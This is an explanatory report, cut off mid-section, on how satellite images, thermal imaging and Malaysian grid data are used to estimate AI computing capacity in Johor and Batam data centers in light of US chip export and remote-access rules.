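# Data-center construction and power data as evidence of undeclared AI computing in Johor, Batam and other hubs

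## Export rules, rented computing and the data-center hubs

Undeclared AI computing consists of AI chips whose number, location or real user nobody has disclosed to the authorities that control their export. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of sensitive technology, is the most important of these authorities. This is because American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the world's advanced AI chips. BIS has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. Since then, developers have built large data centers in Southeast Asia, where companies can install the same chips. The best-known cluster is in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. A smaller one is on Batam, an Indonesian island about 20 kilometers south of Singapore.

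Data centers are hard to hide because they occupy land, need permits and grid connections, and give off a lot of heat. Analysts use satellite images, grid records and building permits to estimate how many chips a place could run, then compare that estimate with what local customers plausibly need or with the number of chips imported. A mismatch may point to undeclared users or chips. Physical evidence can indicate capacity somewhat directly, but it gives only indirect evidence of who uses that capacity and whether the use breaks a rule.

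### What the chips do and why power measures them

An AI chip is a processor that carries out enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. Training a large AI model and running it for users both consist mostly of this arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs up to about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that is good enough for much AI work. Companies that train leading models link tens of thousands of these chips together.

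The United States controls advanced chips and their buyers, rather than trying to sort harmless calculations from dangerous ones, because the same chip can serve a shopping site or a weapons laboratory. In its newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS argues that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that support military and intelligence work, and it lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses it fears. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), describes a wider aim of limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, including civilian ones.

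Outsiders can rarely count the chips inside a data center, but they can often estimate its power supply, which limits how many chips it can run. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and an Nvidia server holding eight of them draws up to about 10 kilowatts, including its other processors, memory and fans. Operators have to arrange the power supply long before the servers arrive. The industry also describes data-center size in terms of power. *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), a South Dakota Legislative Research Council briefing for state legislators, cites the International Energy Agency's definition of a "hyperscale" data center as one that consumes 100 megawatts (MW) or more, roughly what 80,000 American households use.

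A megawatt figure is of little use until one knows what it covers. IT power is the power available to servers and network equipment. Facility power is IT power plus cooling, lighting and the losses in converting electricity from grid voltage to what the servers need. Dividing facility power by IT power gives power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = facility power / IT power

A site with 70 MW of facility power and a PUE of 1.4 has 50 MW for its computers. An analyst who mistook the 70 MW for IT power would overstate the possible number of chips by 40%. Press reports often do not make clear which figure a company has announced.

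Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same 8-bit performance. Nvidia's later B200 counts as about 2.3 H100e.

This arithmetic doesn't show whether the chips are there or who is using them. A building with 50 MW of IT power may be half empty, or full of ordinary servers that store photographs and process bank payments. Colocation, which is common in data centers, makes the users harder to identify. The operator rents out powered space, and the tenant brings its own servers. The tenant may be a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, and the neocloud's customer may be in another country. The building permit will then name the operator and the import papers will name the neocloud, but neither will name the company that trains its models on the chips, even if nobody is concealing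 anything.

### Why builders chose Johor and Batam

Johor and Batam have spare land and room for large new power connections, which Singapore lacks. They are also close enough to Singapore to draw on its customers, its finance and one of the world's densest collections of undersea internet cables. A signal crosses 50 kilometers of optical fiber in about a quarter of a millisecond, so for most purposes a server in Johor is as good as one in Singapore. When Singapore's government held back new data centers, part of the demand moved to these two places. Batam has the added advantage of being a free trade zone.

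These ordinary commercial reasons would have produced some kind of building boom without any export controls. The controls added another possible reason. For most of the time developers were building in Johor, a foreign company could import AI chips there far more easily than into China, and a Chinese company could rent them.

### The rules on selling chips, 2022 to 2026

On October 7, 2022, BIS imposed new controls on advanced computing chips and computers containing them. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that tightened these controls a year later, describes the original measures. From October 2022, exporters needed a license, meaning BIS's permission for a particular transaction, to ship such chips to China. The requirement depended on the destination, so a server shipped to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia generally didn't need a license, even though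 the same server would have needed one if shipped to Shanghai.

The 2023 rule closed that gap. It took effect on November 17, 2023, and kept the China-wide licensing of 2022, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS also added a test based on the buyer's headquarters, which the law firm Crowell & Moring also dates to November 17 in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered Entities Worldwide* (2026). Exporters now needed a license to supply a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the American list of countries under arms embargo, which includes China.

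In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. The rule also moved the headquarters test from one section of the regulations to another. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Exporters asked whether the headquarters test still applied, but got no clear public answer for a year. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, added to the confusion by finding that the announcement was a "rule" that BIS should have submitted to Congress.

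BIS settled the question on May 31, 2026, with guidance confirming that the headquarters test still applied, because the test was older than the Diffusion Rule and the policy of non-enforcement had never covered it (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). So in BIS's view, a sale to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary in, say, December 2025 needed a license, even if the exporter could point to a year of uncertainty. Until further notice, the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" of data centers to stop using chips already in place. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define "bona fide operators."

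Chips that require a license can also be sold legally if BIS grants one. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved BIS's review of certain chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case judgment. Finding a controlled chip in Chinese hands therefore does not establish a violation unless we also know that no license covered it.

### Renting chips before and after November 19, 2026

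All these rules concerned the movement of hardware. They did not cover remote access, which means using chips in another country over a network, usually by renting them. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. As a result, from November 2023 a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license to receive a rack of H100 servers, but it could rent an identical rack in the same Johor hall from a Singaporean owner without a license.

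When most of the published evidence about Johor was accumulating, proof that a Chinese company was using chips there was generally not proof of a violation. Even critics of the practice described it as a gap in the law. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, spoke of loopholes that China had exploited "for years". BIS presents its 2026 rule as a new control. But Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also contains assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely, and calls these assertions "significant but contestable", so some past rentals may yet end in a dispute.

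The remote-access rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Anyone who exports or re-exports the chips, or transfers them within a country, needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), at a single data center or across linked ones. Data centers count as linked when a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

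The threshold is lower than it looks. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. For the H100 that is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, and

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

A Chinese customer thus crosses the threshold with about 760 H100s. These fill 95 eight-chip servers and need around one megawatt of IT power, roughly a hundredth of what a hyperscale site needs. Satellite images will not reveal a tenant of that size inside a larger building. If a Chinese company rents enough capacity to show up in construction data, there will be little doubt that it exceeds the threshold, and the dispute will be about who the user is and what the supplier knew. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so credible public reporting about a site might count against a supplier even if it is not proof.

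Several provisions affect how one should read evidence from the hubs:

- The rule reaches changes of use. An operator in Johor that imported chips for a local customer and later rents them to a Chinese one, above the threshold, needs a license for the change.
- Data centers that were already serving such customers before publication have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". A Chinese tenant of long standing, seen in Johor in December 2026, is therefore not yet a sign of a breach.
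- Commercial recommender systems, the software with which online shops and social media companies choose what to show people, are exempt. Some Chinese internet companies could have large and lawful needs under this heading, and a megawatt spent on recommendations looks the same from outside as one spent on training.

The rule also means that exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer is, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries. Diversion means moving controlled chips to a user or country not authorized to receive them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the suppliers file reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

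Given these dates, the legal meaning of the same fact depends on the year. The table uses Malaysia as an example and omits individual licenses and special restrictions, such as those on military users.

| What happened | Oct. 2022 to Nov. 16, 2023 | Nov. 17, 2023 to Nov. 18, 2026 | Since Nov. 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips go to mainland China | License necessary | License necessary | License necessary |
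| Chips go to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Generally free | License necessary | License necessary |
| Chips go to a Malaysian or Singaporean company in Malaysia | Generally free | Generally free (BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule) | License necessary |
| A Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia | Generally free | Generally free | License necessary above 12,000,000 TPP; 90 days' grace for existing services |

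### Three meanings of "undeclared"

Writers on the subject use "undeclared" for situations that differ widely in legal status and in the evidence that would reveal them.

In most cases, the chips are at a known site and only their user is undisclosed. The operator advertises the building, a neocloud has imported the servers openly, and the rental contract keeps the customer's name private. Construction and power data can confirm the site's capacity but not identify the customer. Suspicion arises when the site is larger than local demand and the known foreign tenants would explain. Before November 2026, the undisclosed customer's use of the chips was usually lawful. Since then, whether it was legal to supply the chips to that site can depend on who the customer is.

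BIS may also know that a company bought several thousand chips and shipped them to Malaysia, but not which building they are in. Satellite images and grid records are most useful in this case, because a new substation beside a windowless hall is hard to disguise. But an unknown location proves little by itself, since companies also keep addresses confidential for security reasons. Once the site is found, the legal position still depends on who owns the chips and who uses them.

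The most serious case is when chips are declared at a site but are not there. Export papers list a data center in Johor as the destination, but the servers never arrive, or they arrive and are then moved elsewhere. Johor would then be a transit hub for controlled chips. The sign in the power data would be too little electricity for the declared chips, rather than excess capacity, and BIS has included this among its warning signs for exporters since 2025. If the missing chips went to mainland China without a license, the shipment broke rules in force since October 2022, regardless of the dispute over rented computing. But the inference requires a reliable count of the chips that should be at the site, which photographs cannot provide. The same gap would also appear if the servers were simply in a warehouse until the grid company connected the building.

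## Finding and measuring data centers in satellite images

To compare chips with buildings, analysts need to estimate how much computing the buildings can power. They usually begin with satellite images, because anyone can buy them and neither the operator nor the host government has to cooperate. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of large AI data centers, gives the fullest public account of the procedure in its *Methodology*. Its analysts find a site, study it through photographs, permits and company statements, and then estimate its IT power and computing capacity.

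### Finding a site and recognizing it

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other databases, and then looks for the building in satellite images. When a lead names only a city or county, its analysts search the area by eye. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for large patches of freshly cleared land, zoomed in on the buildings there, and compared them with an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. Companies reuse their designs, so the resemblance was good evidence. If the search fails, the analysts look for an address in permits and other documents.

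Searching without a lead is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide by a trained imagery analyst, says that finding even hyperscale sites from scratch may not be feasible. From above, a data hall can look like a warehouse, since both are large buildings with flat, often pale roofs.

The equipment around the hall helps to tell them apart. Epoch AI's analysts look for three things in combination:

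- Cooling equipment stands beside the hall or on its roof, usually as rectangular units with fans on top.
- Backup generators, which mostly burn diesel, look like thin rectangular boxes in a regular row along the hall. They have no fans on top, though exhaust stacks may be visible.
- A substation, which brings grid electricity down to a usable voltage, is an open gray yard in the United States, with transformers and steel frames.

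A hall with only trucks and loading bays along its edges is probably a warehouse. These patterns come mostly from American sites, and they vary. Chinese operators often put the substation inside a plain building, and so do some operators in the United Arab Emirates, where the heat is a reason to keep the equipment indoors. A substation next to a data hall may also serve other customers.

Satellite detection stops working for small sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports on an image classifier that tries to pick out data centers in satellite photographs. In the available sample, it recognized every data center above 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Cooling explains much of the difference. A 10 MW data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large chiller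 plants that small buildings rarely have. Among US commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. A 1 MW data center can use the sort of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis. That analysis also concerns recognizing data centers in a sample, which is easier than searching a whole province. The threshold in the American remote-access rule, about one megawatt of H100s, is far below the size at which satellite images are reliable, even when the Chinese customer is the only one in the building.

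### What different images show, and when

The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites supply free images at a resolution of 10 meters, meaning that each pixel covers 10 meters of ground on a side. Analysts can see land clearing, new roads, the outlines of large buildings and the completion of roofs, and the images are frequent enough to date these steps. Janosov, in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, used Sentinel-2 to track plant cover and detected a construction date at 19 large US sites.

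Identifying equipment requires much finer images. A cooling-tower fan 5.5 meters wide is smaller than a Sentinel-2 pixel but about 18 pixels across in a 30-centimeter image. The Federation of American Scientists guide recommends 50-centimeter resolution or better for recognizing the main features of a site. Epoch AI needs 30 centimeters or better to count the small fans on each chiller. Such images have been widely available commercially since at least 2024, according to US Commerce Department data in Planet Labs Germany's *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2607140028*, a submission to the German parliament's lobby register. They can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, so an analyst may have only two or three good images of a campus.

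A series of images lets analysts follow a project from site clearing through foundations, steel frame, roof and cladding to the installation of cooling equipment. They usually can't see when the operator starts using the servers, so they have to estimate that date. In *Google Omaha* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the first building began operating in April 2024, because the roof had been complete for six months and the equipment outside had looked finished for five. In October 2025 the third building had all its generators but fans on only two of its cooling towers. By mid-May 2026 it looked almost complete, and Epoch AI estimated that it would begin operating on June 30. It forecasts two more buildings for 2028, mainly because Google has cleared enough land for them.

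A data center can therefore have a finished roof months before it does any computing. At OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, four buildings were structurally complete and roofed but still being fitted out, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) listed them as not yet confirmed operational. Counting roofs in a place with as much construction as Johor would overstate the capacity in use.

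Satellite images can also be used to check company announcements. In October 2024, Khazna Data Centers announced a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and promised it would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. On April 21, 2025, it reported that the "steel structures" were complete. The Federation of American Scientists guide compares this claim with satellite images, which show that the foundations were still unfinished on April 3 and that the steel frame neared completion only around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the guide acknowledges. But the April announcement also said the initial phase would be completed in December 2026, which fits the images much better than the original date.

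Clouds are a problem near the equator, where Johor and Batam lie, because they block ordinary satellite photographs, and waiting for a clear day leaves gaps in the record. The images in free online maps may also be old. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used such images to check the locations and sizes of American sites, and cautions that some new buildings may not appear in them yet.

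### From cooling equipment to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, and the operator has to remove that heat as fast as the servers produce it. Cooling capacity therefore limits how much power the computers can use. Epoch AI built its cooling model from the specifications of hundreds of products. The model relates a cooling unit's capacity to features visible from above: the type of equipment, the number and diameter of the fans, and the floor space.

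Analysts identify the type of cooling equipment first because the same number of fans can mean very different capacities. A cooling tower usually removes heat by evaporating water and has a few very large fans. An air-cooled chiller is a boxy machine that releases heat directly to the outside air, typically through a grid of small fans. A site can have both, as does Colossus, Elon Musk's xAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The Federation of American Scientists guide also shows cooling towers at AirTrunk's data center in Iskandar Puteri, Johor.

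After counting the units and estimating the capacity of each, the analyst applies two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the IT equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. The cooling system has to remove some of this heat, but the facility also uses power for other things, so total cooling capacity should lie between IT power and facility power. The overhead is then between 1 and the peak PUE.

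Peak PUE is the ratio of a facility's total power capacity to its IT power capacity, whereas the PUE figures that companies publish are usually based on average energy use over a year. Peak PUE tends to be somewhat higher because cooling works hardest on hot days. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, which would include most colocation operators in Johor. The choice matters when an analyst compares the result with grid records, because 100 MW of IT power means 120 MW of facility power at 1.2 and 140 MW at 1.4.

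### The Omaha check

Epoch AI illustrates the model with one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Seven cooling towers are visible, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, and the model gives them a combined cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. For comparison, the analysts took a figure from a permit document, a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat:

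144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

Epoch AI describes the result as an almost exact match. However, the permitted flow seems to belong to two buildings. The same figure appears in NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft document from Nebraska's environmental regulator. It names the operator as Westwood Solutions LLC, so the link to Google is an inference from the identical flow and the matching layout. The fact sheet lists 14 towers, seven at each of two buildings, with two cells per tower and 5,160 gallons a minute per cell. All 28 cells together make 144,480 gallons. The seven towers of one building account for half of that:

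72,240 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 105.9 MW

If this reading is right, the model overestimated the building's cooling capacity by a factor of about two. The mistake does not seem to have carried over into Epoch AI's database, which lists 79 MW of IT power for each Omaha building. A cooling capacity of 210.5 MW would imply at least 175 MW of IT power, even with an overhead of 1.2. A capacity of 106 MW leaves a much smaller gap, which one spare tower out of seven could explain.

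### How large the errors are

Epoch AI reports that the cooling model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of the comparison value where one was available. It expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 MW.

The narrower range, 77% to 118%, probably understates the model's error. Some of the reference values are estimates, such as IT power calculated from a reported number of chips. Epoch AI's analysts also adjusted the model after a first comparison with the reference data showed larger errors, so the published comparison does not test the model on new cases. They describe their estimates as "near-perfect" in the two cases where they had a true cooling capacity, but if Omaha is one of these, only one other case remains. Estimates based on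 product specifications alone could be off by up to a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The factor of 1.4 is the better guide for a site that nobody has checked by other means.

Misidentifying the type of cooling equipment can cause a larger error than miscounting fans. When the analysts applied their cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. The analysts noticed the mistake because the estimate was so large, but a similar mistake that turned 60 MW into 100 MW might have entered the database unquestioned.

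Operators also differ in how much cooling equipment they install for the same computers. Epoch AI's *Google Cedar Rapids* (2026) reports that permits for the Google site in Iowa suggest more than twice as many cooling towers per building as in Omaha, although the power per building appears about the same. Applying Omaha's ratio of towers to megawatts would therefore probably overestimate Cedar Rapids' power by more than a factor of two.

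Other evidence can narrow the range. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources on power, including company reports and estimates based on cooling equipment and chips. These gave 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and the analysts settled on 147 MW. For Colossus, in Tennessee, the Federation of American Scientists guide gives cooling-based estimates of about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. A new substation there was about the same size as an older one that the local utility had described as 150 MW, so the guide inferred a similar capacity, which the utility's later plans confirmed. Johor has fewer public documents of this kind than Tennessee, so estimates there depend more heavily on satellite images.

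When analysts add up many sites to get a total for a hub, independent errors partly cancel, but shared errors don't. If developers in Johor install more spare cooling than the American sites the model is based on, every estimate will be too high, and adding them up won't reduce the percentage error.

### Heat as evidence of use

Cooling equipment in an image is evidence of capacity, but an idle site can have as much of it as a busy one. An ordinary image sometimes also shows water vapor above cooling towers, which Epoch AI's analysts have treated as a sign that a building is operating. At one campus, Epoch AI (2026) judged two buildings to be running close to full capacity because vapor was rising from five of the seven towers at each. Vapor is a rough guide at best, since a tower can produce it at part load. Plumes are also harder to see in warm air like Johor's.

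Thermal infrared cameras, which record heat instead of reflected sunlight, offer a more direct test. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposed using them to find undeclared data centers, because large numbers of chips give off heat that is hard to mask. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggested that a working data center might also stand out by staying within a narrow temperature range all day. There are now some results from actual sites.

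One of the clearest examples of thermal imaging comes from Memphis, where xAI powered Colossus partly with gas turbines. In April 2025, aerial photographs taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), an advocacy group, showed 35 turbines at the site. The city's mayor said that only 15 were running. SELC then commissioned a thermal flight, and its *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* reported that the images showed more than 30 in operation. In January 2026, reporters flew a thermal drone over another xAI power plant, in Southaven, Mississippi. Several experts analyzed the images, and Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* found 15 turbines running without permits. Gas turbines are easier to detect this way than a data hall's cooling equipment, though, because their exhaust is extremely hot.

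SynMax, a company that sells satellite and drone monitoring, flew over data halls at a campus in Red Oak, Texas, where each unit has a listed capacity of 52 MW. SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* reports that one unit was already operating on January 21, 2026, although an industry database listed it as under construction, with a start date of February 28. Another unit was operating as listed, and two more looked finished but were not running. An analyst using ordinary photographs could have counted four completed units, or 208 MW, when only two, or 104 MW, were operating.

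Thermal cameras in orbit would be more useful where analysts cannot fly drones. The British company SatVu published a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) says the heat patterns make clear which chillers, transformers and parts of the site are active, and it presents the image as showing near-real-time activity. But *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* points out that the satellite that probably took the image had failed in December 2023, two years before publication. SatVu launched a replacement, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026.

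Thermal infrared satellites can work at night, but over Johor they have the same trouble with cloud as ordinary satellites. *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (2026), a paper on filling gaps caused by cloud, explains that water droplets and ice crystals absorb the radiation, so over a cloudy area the sensor measures the temperature of the cloud top. Thin cloud also makes the ground look cooler than it is. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) is therefore wrong to promise monitoring "regardless of weather".

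These thermal surveys showed which equipment was running on a particular day, but none measured power in megawatts. Thermal images also can't show what work the chips are doing. The warm chillers in Rockdale, for example, belonged to a bitcoin mine. The images from a drone flight over Abilene show only that the cooling was working and something was producing heat, although SynMax called the warm cooling equipment "definitive evidence" of AI workloads on a particular model of Nvidia server.

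### What the images miss

Some large data centers have no obvious cooling equipment outside. The main example is Amazon's standard building, which has no visible rooftop fans but can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover this design, which the group expects to become less practical as operators pack more power into each rack. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, so an analyst can count only the cooling towers.

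Smaller sites are a bigger gap. Epoch AI's database prioritizes the largest data centers, and the group concedes that many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. Its coverage has still grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the first 13 sites, all American, at about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46% of deployed capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden or undeclared, since much of it may be in ordinary data centers that the group has not yet studied or that are too small for its list. Because the interval is so wide, subtracting the chips at known sites from the world total is not a reliable way to estimate how many are missing.

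Deliberate concealment would make data centers harder to find and measure. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites with the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They also call the evidence on concealment thin. Concealment is a secondary worry in Johor because the largest campuses there are in plain view and their operators advertise them.

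Scher and Thiergart consider satellite images unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, even when the buildings are visible. In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that such images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because it is hard to determine from them the number of chips, their type and their power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists guide accepts that satellites cannot see the chips, but defends the images as a way to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity. It adds that images taken before the roof goes on may show the planned rows of racks. An analyst would still have to infer which chips were installed there.

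Ownership is also hard to determine from images. Epoch AI writes that even with a perfect analysis of a site, it sometimes does not know who uses the site or how they share it. It studied one of Johor's largest campuses with satellite and drone images, but Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) still lists the owner of the chips as unknown.

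## Grid connection requests, reserved power and measured load

When photographs don't show whether a data hall is running, analysts can sometimes find out from the electricity supplier. In peninsular Malaysia, which includes Johor, the supplier is Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), a listed company that owns the grid. TNB has to plan its network around its largest customers, and it tells investors and ministers how much power data centers have contracted and how much they use. Its meters measure all the electricity entering a site, so its load figures are for facility power, which includes cooling.

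Reserved power, which Malaysian reports usually call "maximum demand", is the most that TNB has contracted to supply to a site. It is easy to confuse with measured load, which is the power the site actually draws. In March 2026, the data centers that TNB had connected were drawing less than a quarter of their reserved power.

### From inquiry to running load

A developer usually starts by asking the grid company whether the network near a piece of land could carry, say, 200 MW. This inquiry costs almost nothing and shows only that someone is interested in the site. In a formal application, the developer names a site, an amount of power and a date, and the grid company's engineers work out which new lines and transformers the project would need. By then the developer has spent some money on planning but may still have no tenant, loan or government approval.

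A signed electricity supply agreement is much better evidence. The Malaysian bank RHB, which met TNB's management in July 2026, reported that all the data centers were on "take-or-pay" terms for their first five years of operation. Under such terms, a customer pays for an agreed amount of electricity whether or not it uses that much, and RHB expects TNB to recover its entire investment this way. A signature therefore shows that a company has accepted a large financial risk, but not that anyone has started building.

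The substation comes next, and analysts can look for it in satellite images. Its size roughly indicates how much power the site might eventually draw, but a developer may build it for a whole campus before finishing the first hall. The racks may still be empty when the grid company energizes the connection. Only a rising load proves that equipment is running. Operators fill a hall over months, and the load rises as they switch on each batch of servers.

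TNB's fast-track scheme, the Green Lane Pathway, has cut the time for a grid connection from 36 months to as little as 12, according to The Star's *TNB’s RM43bil grid modernisation gears up for rapid growth* (2026). In October 2026 TNB promised to connect approved data centers within a year, The Star's *TNB pledges to connect approved data centres to the grid* (2026) reports. Princeton Digital Group's 190 MW campus at Sedenak, in Johor, went through the scheme. It has a supply agreement and a connection that TNB energized within 12 months, according to Bernama's *TNB Eyes 5,000 MW By 2035 To Support Malaysia’s Data Centre Expansion*. This shows that the campus has power, but not how much of the 190 MW its tenants use.

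It is harder to say how many projects drop out, because TNB publishes running totals, which can keep growing even when some projects are cancelled. Outsiders have mostly isolated examples. A committee that vets data-center projects in Johor had rejected about 30% of applications by late 2024 because the applicants had not shown that they would use water and energy sustainably. The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access*, a Reuters report, adds that the approval rate has since risen as applicants have learned the process. The property companies UEM Sunrise and Logos scrapped a 350 MW data center in Johor a year after announcing it, according to Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom*. Neither case shows how often companies sign with TNB and then give up, which is the rate an analyst would most like to know. The take-or-pay terms probably keep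 that rate well below the dropout rate for inquiries.

Early connection requests can far exceed real demand, as they do in Texas. In June 2026 the state's main grid operator, ERCOT (2026), adopted a new process for more than 450 gigawatts (GW) of requested load, several times the most its grid has ever delivered at once. The process puts mature, fully studied projects in a separate category.

### What Malaysia's totals count

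On November 4, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, told reporters that the country had 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) repeats the figure without breaking it down by project stage, so a reader could easily mistake it for the current size of the industry.

The minister's total can't be the load that data centers draw now. The Star's *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026) reports that demand from all users in peninsular Malaysia reached a record peak of 21,469 MW on April 23, 2026. Adding the rest of the country doesn't raise that figure much, since the peninsula accounts for about 80% of national demand, according to Dawn's *Malaysia steps on gas, cuts coal use as power demand surges* (2026). The minister's total is even higher than the 20.9 GW of data-center capacity that the energy ministry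 is aiming for by 2040, according to Focus Malaysia's *Western data centre shift fuels Malaysia’s utility demand*. New power stations won't be able to supply that much soon, since the government expects to add 9 GW of gas-fired capacity by 2032, none of it in 2026 or 2027, according to BusinessToday's *Data Centres Drive Malaysia’s Power Demand To Record High* (2026).

TNB's own figures are much smaller. It supplied 36 operating data centers through the first quarter of 2026, and another 23 were under construction, according to the energy ministry in Bernama's *TNB Supplies Power To 36 Data Centres Through 1Q 2026* (2026). These are the 59 projects for which RHB says TNB has secured supply. Focus Malaysia reports a load of 1,054 MW in March 2026 and talks on a further 10 GW.

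| What the figure counts | Data centers or projects | Power | Multiple of measured load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister's total, November 2026 | 117 | about 23,500 MW | 22 |
| Signed supply agreements, mid-2026 | 59 | 8,300 MW | 7.9 |
| Operating sites, reserved power, March 2026 | 36 | 4,500 MW | 4.3 |
| Measured load, March 2026 | 36 | 1,054 MW | 1 |

The signed agreements and the 10 GW under discussion add up to 18.3 GW. The other 5 GW or so in the minister's total may be newer requests and sites outside the peninsula, but this is a guess.

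The ministry calls the 4,500 MW in the third row "planned supply capacity". Financial analysts tend to describe it as "completed" capacity, which suggests that data halls for that much equipment are already built. But a site can count as operating when only its first building is in use, so Malaysia's finished halls may have room for less than 4,500 MW of equipment today.

Totals for Johor also combine data centers at different stages. A state official told Nikkei Asia that Johor had 15 operating data centers, 11 under construction and 25 with approval, for a combined capacity of 5.3 GW. The property consultancy Knight Frank counted 12 operating data centers with about 370 MW in December 2024, according to The Star. Johor's operating capacity has certainly grown since then, but most of the difference between the two capacity figures comes from sites that were not yet running.

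### Why companies reserve more than they use

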